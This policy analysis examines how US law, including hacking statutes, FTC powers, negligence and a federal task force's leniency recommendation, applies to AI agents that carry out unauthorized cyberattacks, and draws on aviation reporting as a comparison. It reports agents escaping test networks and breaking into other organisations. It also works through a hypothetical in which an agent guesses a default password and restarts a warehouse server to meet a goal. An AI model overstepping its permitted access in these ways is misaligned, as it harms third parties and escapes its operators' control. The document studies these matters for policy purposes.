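The administration's own policy was not entirely consistent either. In March the White House had recommended that states, which make most of the law on compensation for damage, should not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*). The recommendation would protect a developer whose agent a criminal used against a hospital, but it does not cover an agent that breaks in without instructions.

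Trump also suggested that the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand, Eastland reported. His officials described a narrower role. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, a description that would not fit OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google.

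### The hacking law and its requirement of intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal hacking law. It punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorization and obtains information. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized.

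In the furniture retailer's case, a prosecutor could show that the model entered the retailer's server and that the developer's engineers were careless, but not that any person intended to enter the server. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he "would not be looking at" a charge under current law for this kind of attack.

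Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued the opposite at a Senate hearing. If readers replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, he said, they would have "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it changes the most important legal fact, which is intent. An employee can intend to break in, and a company can be criminally responsible for what its employees do at work. No court has decided that an AI agent's choices count as its developer's intent.

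A recent ruling makes that step harder. Amazon had told the AI company Perplexity to keep its web browser's shopping assistant off Amazon's site. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking law, because the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Stockopedia reported that one judge had asked during the argument whether an AI agent ever has intent.

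The ruling gives developers only limited protection. Perplexity won largely because its servers never contacted Amazon's directly, but sent instructions to the customer's browser, which did. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that a court might decide differently if an agent contacts another company's servers without going through the user's device. When a developer tests its own agents, no customer is involved, and the agents may well run on the developer's own servers. A court could therefore find that the developer accessed the victim's computer but lacked intent.

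Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, make the best case for applying the law to developers in *AI Gone Rogue*. They cite a provision on recklessness and argue that a company might be reckless if it switched off a model's safeguards, told the model to exploit weaknesses and left it a route to the internet. OpenAI did roughly this. The route was its test network's one link to the outside, through another company's software.

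The provision, however, applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and then "recklessly causes damage", so the access itself must be intentional. The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite also involve intentional access. Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disabled much of the early internet in 1988, did not mean to cause that much damage, but he did write the program to enter other people's computers. In a 2021 case, the carmaker Porsche chose to send the software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car.

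Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, gave Johnson a different answer, saying that the first company whose agents broke out could say it had not known they would, but that no company could say this after the second, third or fourth case. This is a good argument that developers know the general risk, but prosecutors would still have to connect that knowledge to a particular break-in. They would have a much stronger case if an engineer saw an agent inside someone else's server and let it continue.

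The knowledge requirement therefore favors a developer that rarely checks its logs, as does a reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an attack. Just Security makes the related point that generative AI's unpredictability arguably shields developers from criminal liability.

Victims can also sue under the hacking law, and they need to prove only that their claims are more likely true than not. They must still prove that the access was intentional and that they lost at least $5,000 within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). For most companies, hiring specialists to investigate a break-in would easily cost that much.

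Prosecutors' choices may depend partly on who the victim and the developer are. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that prosecutors might have an easier case if an agent disrupted critical infrastructure, and might be more eager to charge a Chinese developer. More damage would make a prosecution more attractive, but it would not prove the missing intent.

### What the FTC could do

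The FTC can act against "unfair" business practices as well as broken promises to customers, and it can do so without proving that anybody meant to do harm. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The commission has used this power for years against companies with poor data security, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld that use in a case against the hotel company Wyndham. The FTC could try the same against a developer that tests hacking agents on a badly isolated network.

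The law protects consumers, but the agents mostly broke into companies and public bodies, which would complicate an FTC case. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, and it could also point to the Hugging Face users whose accounts the agents took over. A deception case would be simpler if a developer had assured customers that its tests could not reach the internet.

The commission generally cannot fine a developer for a first offense of this kind, though some of Johnson's sources suggested that fines were possible. It usually obtains an order that requires the company to change its practices, often for 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order.

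The FTC can also order companies to answer written questions about their business even if it doesn't suspect a violation, a power that suits the task force's demand better. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies about companion chatbots. It could send similar orders to the main AI developers, ask them to report every unauthorized agent attack since January, and set a deadline. Unlike the task force's statement, these orders would be legally binding, though they would not create a permanent reporting system.

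It was unclear whether the commission wanted to use its powers. In December 2025 it canceled its order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation.

### Negligence and product liability

Much of the compensation Bessent had in mind would have to come through tort law, which is mostly state law and lets people sue for harm. Two parts of it matter most here.

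A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the damage. The victim doesn't have to prove that the defendant intended any harm. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could.

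Product liability concerns the product more than the company's conduct. The victim must usually prove that a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm. The Next Web notes that courts would first have to accept an autonomous agent as a defective product or a foreseeable risk. Courts have often rejected such claims over software because they saw it as a service. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let design claims go ahead against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) treats the ruling as a major change, although the judge decided only that the case could continue.

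Neither kind of claim assigns all the responsibility to one company. The developer trains the model, chooses its safeguards and writes the warnings. The business that uses the agent decides what to ask for, which passwords to provide and whether a person must approve risky steps. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. LawAI warns that if the user is a criminal, a court may decide that the crime breaks the chain of cause and effect, which would free the developer of liability.

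Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, worries that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He is probably right about laws that require intent. Negligence does not require intent, but nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a company that tests hacking agents. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* adds that judges without technical knowledge could shape the industry in ways nobody planned.

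According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks negligence can still push developers toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Victims may not need to explain how the model works. Anat Lior of Drexel University compared an agent to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern the most capable models.

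Kajunju's point about repeated break-ins is much stronger in a negligence case than in a criminal one, because the victim would have to show only that the developer should have foreseen such an attack. After the summer of 2026, it would be hard for a developer to argue that it couldn't have foreseen one, and each company's disclosures make that argument weaker for the next company.

A less publicized rule may block many of these claims anyway. In many states, a person cannot use negligence or product liability to recover a financial loss from a stranger if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. In 2018 a federal appeals court relied on this rule to reject banks' claims against the supermarket chain Schnucks over the cost of a data breach. A company that spends $200,000 investigating an agent's break-in could have its claim rejected for the same reason.

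### An example: a trucking company's agent breaks into a warehouse

A trucking company uses a developer's AI agent to book unloading times. On a Friday evening, a dispatcher tells it to get a truck unloaded by Saturday morning "whatever it takes". The warehouse's booking site has no open slots, so the agent finds an old administrator page, guesses the default password, moves another customer's booking and restarts the server to apply the change.

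The same server controls the freezers, which stay off until Sunday. A seafood importer loses $300,000 worth of frozen shrimp, and the warehouse pays specialists $40,000 to investigate. The agent is not trying to harm anyone. It fits the law firm Alston & Bird's (2026) description of rogue agents, which may simply pursue an assigned goal by methods they are not authorized to use.

| Who sues whom | Claim | What they must prove | Main difficulty |
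|---|---|---|---|
| Importer against the trucking company | Negligence | The dispatcher's instruction, or the lack of human approval, was careless and led to the loss | The company may say it could not foresee a break-in |
| Importer against the developer | Negligence | The developer knew of the risk and left out a reasonable safeguard | No settled standard of care |
| Importer against the developer | Product liability | The agent is a product, and a defect caused the loss | The court may see the agent as a service |
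| Importer against the warehouse | Negligence or breach of contract | The warehouse left a factory-set password on a server that ran its freezers | Storage contracts often limit compensation |
| Warehouse against either company | Negligence | The same as the importer | The $40,000 may count as purely financial loss |
| Warehouse against either company | Federal hacking law | Somebody intentionally accessed the server without authorization | Nobody told the agent to break in |
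| Trucking company against the developer | Breach of contract | The agent did not work as the contract promised | The developer's terms probably cap what it owes |

The importer has the best claim, because spoiled shrimp is damaged property. The trucking company would be the easiest to sue. It could not avoid responsibility by blaming the agent, since courts generally treat software as the tool of whoever uses it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

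If a jury assigned 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the trucking company and 20% to the warehouse, the importer would collect $150,000, $90,000 and $60,000 from them respectively in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. Some states would instead let the importer collect the full $300,000 from one defendant, which matters if the trucking company goes bankrupt. The warehouse's own claim, if the court allowed it, would be reduced by 20% to $32,000 because of its share of the fault.

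If the trucking company had promised in its contract with the developer to cover claims arising from its use of the agent, the developer might then pass its $150,000 on to the trucking company. The importer never signed that contract, so it could still sue both companies.

The warehouse would have a good clue on Monday, when it found a truck in somebody else's slot, but the furniture retailer has none. When Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organizations in July, two of them had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues. The threat of lawsuits can do little to deter attacks that victims don't know about, so Bessent's approach depends on developers coming forward.

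### Proposals to change the law

By the time of the warning, some members of Congress had concluded that existing law was not enough. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would make developers and the companies that run AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Stanciuc writes that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Courts would not have to find that anyone intended to break in, but they would still have to decide which limits were reasonable.

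Criminal liability could matter even if few cases reached court. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* argues that damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction can lead a court to order a model withdrawn or put the company on supervised probation. Losing a model could hurt a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars more than paying a small sum in damages.

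Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft would impose strict liability, which means a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. The same rule already applies to people who keep tigers, even if they lock them up securely. A plaintiff would no longer have to prove what a careful developer would have done.

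Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work and could discourage developers from releasing open models, because they cannot supervise a model that anyone can download and alter. Kahn also thinks it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. For example, a developer that had to pay for a trucking company's mistakes might prefer to book the unloading times itself.

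Strict liability would also make it more expensive for a company to admit to an attack that the victim hasn't noticed. In November the task force recommended limiting companies' regulatory liability so that they would be more willing to report attacks.

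## What the task force discussed and recommended on 12 November 2026

The task force set up three subcommittees at its first meeting in October. Task force chair Jay Clayton said, according to EconoTimes, that one would coordinate with the private companies that run infrastructure, one would handle incident reporting and response, and one would examine law enforcement. Members discussed the first two subjects on 12 November. No published account of that meeting mentions the third.

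### What the administration confirmed

The Reuters report on the meeting relies on one statement from an administration spokesperson. According to the statement, Emil Michael described progress on national standards under which developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, and members discussed options for getting operators to disclose details of vulnerabilities and attacks. Reuters does not list the options. Constantin and EconoTimes retell the Reuters report, so neither is an independent source.

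"Safety incidents" is broader than "cyberattacks" and could include the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, which involved no break-in. For operators, the statement covers vulnerabilities and attacks.

EconoTimes notes that Reuters did not identify any AI-powered attack on a bank, energy company or emergency service. Officials may have known of such attacks and kept them confidential, or they may have known of very few. Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, so officials could know of few attacks even if many had occurred.

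EconoTimes also notes that Reuters described possible approaches but reported no adopted rule, new legal protection, or date for another meeting or decision.

### The attendance list, model testing and government systems

The other details of the meeting are less certain. The only detailed list of attendees comes from an account that cites an unnamed administration official and contains at least one mistake. The account dates the recommendation to 14 November, a Saturday, but also describes a Thursday meeting.

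That list has Clayton leading the discussion alongside Michael and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It also includes FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Scott Kupor, another vice chair. The names are plausible, since most of these people already worked on AI or cybersecurity policy. But only Michael's contribution appears in the statement Reuters reported.

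If the list is complete, few of the officials who would have to show leniency attended. Ferguson was the only head of an independent regulator on the list, and the FTC has no authority over banks. The list includes nobody from the banking regulators, the SEC, the Energy Department or CISA. Geller reported that CISA had no visible part in the task force from the start. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a member of the task force, is also missing from the list.

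According to the same account, Kupor and Cairncross outlined efforts to protect government systems from AI-powered cyberattacks. Kupor's involvement would make sense because the Senate confirmed him in 2025 as head of the Office of Personnel Management, which the June executive order directed to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Government agencies are also potential victims, and they can report only the intrusions they notice.

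The officials reportedly also discussed the voluntary testing of AI models by the NSA and a Commerce Department center under the June order. They could not have used that order to make the tests compulsory, because a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out mandatory "pre-clearance" of models.

### What the recommendation asks agencies to do

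The text of the recommendation does not appear to be public. The fullest description is a press summary, dated 23 November, of a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). At least two writers have rephrased the task force's words, so the summary's exact wording is weak evidence of what the task force said.

The summary has the task force urging federal agencies to do four things:

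- Give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.
- Make the requirements for reporting incidents clearer and less duplicative.
- Protect operators more strongly from punitive regulatory or administrative action.
- Encourage the government and private companies to share information.

The task force can only advise, so each agency would have to decide whether to follow the recommendation and write its own policy. Agencies have wide freedom to do this without Congress, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. State officials could ignore the recommendation. If the Ohio bank has a state charter, for example, Ohio's banking regulator could still penalize it after a federal agency decided not to.

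#### The reason for leniency

According to the CSIS summary, the task force argued that existing cybersecurity standards may be outdated because more capable AI has made attacks harder to stop. Suppose a regulator expects banks to install urgent updates within 14 days. An AI agent uses a newly published update to build a working attack the same afternoon, and a bank that planned to install the update on day ten loses its customer files on day two. It would be unfair to punish the bank, since it was on schedule to meet the regulator's deadline.

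But this bank broke no rule, so it hardly needs leniency. A promise not to penalize companies would help a bank more if it had missed even the 14-day deadline. The argument is stronger where a rule only requires "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, because an inspector can easily conclude after a break-in that the bank should have done more. If the standards really are outdated, regulators also have a reason to tighten them, which the summary does not mention.

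In the account based on the unnamed official, the outdated standards are instead the ones agencies use to decide when to act against a company, and they discourage companies from sharing information. This is a more direct reason for leniency because it concerns how enforcement affects reporting and does not depend on whether the bank's security was adequate.

#### Twelve months of what?

The 12 months could mean that agencies promise never to penalize a company over a report it makes during that year, or that they hold off from penalties for a year and are then free to act.

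Suppose the policy starts on 1 January 2027 and the Ohio bank reports a break-in on 1 February. Under the first reading, the bank can rely on the promise permanently. Under the second, its regulator could reopen the matter in January 2028 and use the report, which the bank wrote because it expected leniency. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, so the bank would be exposed for most of that time.

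The words "at least" suggest that agencies could extend the period, and the unnamed official reportedly said the limits might last longer than a year. The bank still wouldn't know what happens to old reports when the policy ends. A lawyer would want a written answer before advising the bank to come forward.

A second 12-month period adds to the confusion. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean article relaying a Bloomberg report, explains that in December the White House gave agencies 12 months to prepare measures of their own. This deadline applies to officials, and an agency could use all of it before any company received relief.

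#### "Voluntary" and "good faith"

The flexibility applies to voluntary reports. The Ohio bank must notify its federal regulator within 36 hours, so on an ordinary reading that notice would not qualify. A company in a lightly regulated industry, such as the furniture retailer, makes more of its reports voluntarily and could benefit more often. This is an odd result for a policy meant to encourage banks and power companies to report attacks.

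The category would shrink further once the rule under CIRCIA, the 2022 reporting law, took effect, because many reports that were voluntary for operators in November 2026 would become mandatory. Operators making those reports would get CIRCIA's own protections instead.

The CSIS summary does not define good faith. One possible model is the Justice Department's policies on corporate crime, which generally treat a disclosure as voluntary only if the company makes it reasonably promptly and before there is an imminent threat that the matter will come out anyway. By that test, OpenAI would have struggled to get credit for telling Hugging Face about the probing in May, because it did so only after an independent researcher had raised it. Its email about the Medicare portal would be a closer case, because OpenAI found that breach itself but was slow to write.

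#### Fewer duplicate reports

The request for clearer, less duplicative requirements addresses the industry's complaint about overlapping rules. The CSIS summary does not identify which rules the task force would combine.

Agencies could do part of this work themselves. The banking regulators set the 36-hour deadline by regulation and could change it to match another agency's. But CIRCIA's deadlines are in the statute, so only Congress can change them. The quickest opportunity was the CIRCIA rule, which the White House was reviewing that week. Officials could still have used it to let one report satisfy several agencies.

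#### Protection from punitive action

The protection for operators may be the broadest item. In the CSIS summary, the time limit and the conditions about voluntary reports and good faith apply only to the 12-month flexibility. If the task force meant that distinction, operators could also get protection for reports the law requires, such as the Ohio bank's 36-hour notice.

Much would depend on how "punitive" is defined. A fine is punitive, but an order to replace the faulty program within 30 days is meant to protect customers, even if it costs the bank more than the fine would have. Federal contracting rules allow the government to bar a company from new contracts to protect itself, but expressly forbid doing so as punishment. An electricity company that lost its contract with a military base after reporting a break-in would probably feel punished, even though the loss would not count as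 punishment under those rules.

A narrow definition would still be worth having. Regulators need to be able to make a bank fix the security gap that let an intruder in, and a policy that stopped them would put the bank's customers at risk.

### Who would get the relief

Accounts differ on whom the recommendation would help. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* ("AI: the United States wants to let the models play in peace", 2026) presents it as a favor to AI companies. According to its introduction, the task force is encouraging regulators not to crack down on companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. In the account based on the unnamed official, the beneficiaries are also AI companies.

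The CSIS summary refers to companies "affected by" AI-driven cyberattacks, which normally means victims. But it describes the 12-month flexibility as being for companies that report in good faith, without limiting it to victims or to one industry. It mentions operators separately, in the item on punitive action. The spokesperson's statement to Reuters links the fear of legal consequences only to operators, and mentions developers in connection with standards.

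The broad reading has the most support. Under it, the flexibility would be open to any company that voluntarily reports a vulnerability or an incident in good faith, and operators would get some additional protection. The White House's December memo supports this reading. It reportedly tells agencies to review their policies so that they can limit the liability of individuals and companies that report voluntarily, including those reporting incidents that no law requires them to disclose. But the memo came almost four weeks after the meeting, and its drafters may have widened the original idea, so it is only supporting evidence.

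LeMagIT's version is therefore too narrow, but the published descriptions don't rule out the possibility it identifies, that a developer reports an attack by its own model. The table applies the broad reading to the cases used so far.

| Report | Is it voluntary? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The Ohio bank tells CISA that an intruder copied customer files | Yes, until CIRCIA's duties begin | 12-month flexibility, plus the protection for operators |
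| The Ohio bank tells its federal regulator about a serious disruption within 36 hours | No | Perhaps the protection for operators |
| The furniture retailer reports an unknown intruder | Yes | 12-month flexibility |
| A developer reports that its test model broke into the retailer | Yes, as no general federal law requires it | Covered if "companies" includes those that caused the attack |
| The same developer reports after a researcher has found the attack | Doubtful | Probably none |
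| The trucking company reports that the agent it was using broke into a warehouse | Yes | The same uncertainty as for the developer |

The retailer and the developer could be reporting the same break-in. An agency that forgave both would be excusing the retailer for weak security and the developer for the attack itself, and the case for excusing the retailer is much stronger. Agencies could, for instance, give victims full relief but only reduce a developer's penalty, or give a developer relief only after it had told the victim. No published description of the recommendation distinguishes between victims and developers.

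Some companies are also both victims of AI-powered cyberattacks and developers of the models that carried them out. In July, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own research clusters.

Regulatory relief would help developers less than LeMagIT's headline implies. They had no dedicated federal regulator in November, and their larger risks were lawsuits and possible new legislation, which agencies do not control. A bank, by contrast, has inspectors who visit regularly and can restrict its business.

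### Can the October warning still stand?

A promise of leniency can look like a reversal of the October warning, quoted by Stan, that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

The change from October to November is smaller than it looks. The October warning was for developers, while the administration's November statement raised operators' legal fears. Both positions can also apply to the same developer, since officials could be lenient if it reports a break-in within days and severe if it hides one for three months. Prosecutors have long treated companies this way. The October demand that developers repair the harm also still stands. An official quoted in 정's article said companies would remain responsible for dealing with an incident and preventing another.

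The tone changed from a threat to an offer. But the task force's leaders had never explained the threat, and agencies had not yet adopted the offer, so a developer in mid-November could not have worked out what it would lose by staying silent or gain by reporting.

The flexibility covers only voluntary reports, which conflicts with the October warning that developers must report. Because the warning created no legal duty, developers' reports remain voluntary whatever officials demand. A binding national standard of the kind Michael was working toward could change that, and the agencies would then have to extend the flexibility to compulsory reports or leave developers out.

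The recommendation also would not have prevented Anthropic's public rebuke in October, because a rebuke is not a regulatory penalty. An agency could follow every item while officials kept criticizing the companies that came forward.

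## Whether limiting liability makes companies report

The task force's recommendation assumes that companies would report more attacks if they had less to fear from regulators. This is probably true of some companies. Others worry more about lawsuits, or expect that nobody will find out about the attack.

### How agencies show leniency

The simplest method is enforcement discretion, where an agency announces it will not penalize a certain kind of violation. In March 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services said it would not fine doctors who, in good faith, treated patients over video apps that did not meet federal privacy rules. The rules did not change, and when the policy ended in May 2023, the department gave doctors another 90 days to comply. A 12-month policy on cyberattacks would need a similar plan for when it ends.

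An agency can also reduce penalties. The Treasury's sanctions office normally halves the base penalty for a company that reports its own violation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drops the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its regular checks, reports it within 21 days and meets several other conditions. But the EPA can still collect any money the company saved by breaking the rule. If the Ohio bank had saved $2 million by putting off required repairs to its software, a banking regulator with a similar policy could waive the punitive part of the fine and still collect the $2 million.

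A company that is unsure whether a plan is legal can ask an agency for a no-action letter, in which the agency's staff say they would not recommend enforcement if the company does what it has described. The SEC's staff have issued such letters for decades. A letter helps only if the company's description was accurate, and it generally doesn't bind the agency's leaders. Getting one can take months, so it would be more useful to a bank that wants to join an automated sharing scheme than to one that has just found an intruder.

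### What a federal agency cannot waive

State governments, like private plaintiffs, can still sue a company that a federal agency has forgiven. In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia over the breach that its security chief had hidden, and no federal regulator could have waived that payment. The Century Foundation's *Data Protection Federalism* describes state attorneys general as increasingly prominent in data security and recommends that they strengthen their enforcement and work together.

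State financial regulators have their own rules. New York requires the banks and insurers it licenses to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to account for their compliance every year. *Complementary Approaches or Conflicting Strategies* (Sterns, 2020) examines whether such aggressive enforcement can coexist with the information sharing that the 2015 law encourages.

Congress has set some duties by statute, and an agency cannot change them. Hospitals, for example, must tell patients about a breach of their medical records within 60 days. The federal health department could decide not to fine a hospital that took 90 days, but state attorneys general could still sue the hospital under the same law.

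### An example in numbers

Suppose a company finds that an intruder has stolen customer data. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

If the company stays silent, there is a 0.3 chance that someone finds out. It would then pay 24 in fines and damages, so silence has an expected cost of 0.3 × 24 = 7.2. If the company reports, it has a 0.5 chance of being fined 10 and a 0.5 chance of paying 12 in damages. Reporting therefore has an expected cost of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11, which is more than the expected cost of silence.

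Now suppose the regulator promises not to fine companies that report. The expected cost of reporting falls to 6, which is less than the 7.2 expected cost of staying silent, so the company reports. But if the chance of discovery is only 0.2, the expected cost of staying silent is 4.8, and the company doesn't report despite the promise.

| Chance that someone finds out | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting with a possible fine | Cost of reporting without a fine | Effect of removing the fine |
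|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 11 | 6 | None; the company reports anyway |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 11 | 6 | The company now reports |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 11 | 6 | None; the company stays silent |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 11 | 6 | None; the company stays silent |

With these figures, leniency changes the decision only if the chance of discovery is between 25% and about 46%. Halving the fine, as the sanctions office does, would not persuade the company with a 30% chance of discovery to report, because reporting would still cost 8.5. The regulator would have to cut the fine by more than three quarters.

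The company with a 0.2 chance of discovery will report only if something else changes. Better detection could raise that chance above 0.25. Protection from private lawsuits could also work, since reporting would cost 4 if the chance of paying damages fell from one half to one third. A third option is to raise the cost of being caught after staying silent from 24 to more than 30. For a developer whose victim has noticed nothing, the chance of discovery is perhaps 0.05, so that cost would have to exceed 120.

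Leniency also has to exclude companies that somebody else exposes. Suppose the 24 includes a fine of 10, and the regulator waives that fine for everyone. The expected cost of silence then falls to 0.3 × 14 = 4.2, and the company again chooses not to report.

Few managers would know these probabilities, and the example leaves out lost customers and the possibility of prosecution for a cover-up. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker, though an executive who expects to change jobs within two years may prefer silence even if it is likely to cost the company more.

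Inspections can raise the chance of discovery. In 2020, examiners from New York's financial regulator found that a mortgage lender, Residential Mortgage Services, had not reported a break-in to an employee's email account. The lender paid $1.5 million the following year. AI developers have no comparable inspectors, so a promise of leniency alone is likely to bring in more reports from banks than from developers.

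### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

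The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which does not regulate pilots, took over collecting the reports. The FAA still pays for the program, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot who has, for example, flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA a description of what happened. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then remove the pilot's name and other identifying details, and mail back the strip of the form with the name on it, stamped with the date. The pilot keeps the strip as proof of the report.

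The FAA does not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if all of these conditions apply:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
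- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day when the pilot noticed it or should have noticed it.

NASA does not protect reports about crimes or accidents. It passes them on, with names, to the Justice Department or to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and has recently received around 100,000 a year. It has received more than two million in all. Some of the growth is because airlines' own reporting programs now forward many reports automatically. NASA has used the reports to send thousands of alerts about hazards such as confusing charts and runway markings.

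It is harder to show that the reports prevented crashes. Fatal airline accidents became much rarer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved. NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is.

Denmark's experience is better evidence that leniency affects reporting. In 2001 it changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to more than 900 in the first year after it. The new system also made reporting compulsory, so leniency cannot explain the whole increase, but an increase of that size is hard to explain without it.

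Pilots have more to gain from reporting a mistake than most companies have from reporting a cyberattack. Controllers and radar may well have recorded the pilot's mistake already, so it is likely to be discovered anyway. When two aircraft pass too close, usually nobody is hurt and nobody sues, so once the FAA waives the penalty, the pilot has almost nothing to lose by reporting. But the Ohio bank has customers whose files are gone, and they can sue.

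The aviation system would not even protect the bank if it treated a theft of customer files as it treats an accident. A cyberattack system closely modeled on it would mostly cover near misses, such as an intruder stopped in time or an agent that left its test network but did no damage. OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face in May 2026 in a near miss of this kind, and an early report would have exposed OpenAI to little liability.

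Two parts of the system would be difficult to copy. Its requirement that a violation be inadvertent would exclude hardly any developers, because almost every unauthorized agent attack is inadvertent from the developer's point of view. The system also depends on sending reports to a body that cannot punish the people who submit them, but one of the task force's leaders chairs the FTC, which can punish companies.

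### The Senate telecom bill and EPIC's objections

On 13 November, the day after the task force met, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, criticized a Senate bill that it says would limit companies' liability for poor cybersecurity. The bill is separate from the task force's recommendation and mostly concerns security standards, but EPIC's objection applies to both.

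Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the bill in September in response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed hacking campaign. According to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*, the hackers got into at least nine telecommunications companies, including Verizon and AT&T. They took records of who had called whom, when and from where, and in some cases intercepted calls and texts.

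The U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026) would create a working group in the Commerce Department to write voluntary security practices. Its members would include officials from CISA, the NSA and other agencies, and representatives of phone companies, equipment makers, and software and cloud providers. A Commerce official and an industry member would co-chair it. The group would have 18 months to write the practices and would review them every two years or after a major incident, according to Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*. Companies could then pay an independent assessor to certify that they follow the practices.

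The bill would not restore the binding rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) scrapped in November 2025. Those rules would have required phone companies to secure their networks and certify every year that they had a plan for managing cyber risks. The Record notes that Warner had criticized the decision to scrap them, when he and other Democrats were warning that voluntary codes without penalties would not stop the Chinese hackers. Cruz argues that "rigid federal mandates" quickly become outdated.

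News reports on the bill's introduction did not mention liability. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by its executive director, Alan Butler, argues that the bill would limit both the liability of "major technology firms" and the states' power to act against them. Although it is a telecom bill, its definitions also cover companies in the supply chain. Butler mainly objects to the timing. AI systems have been finding weaknesses in old software at an alarming rate, so he thinks this is a dangerous time to reduce the pressure on companies to fix them.

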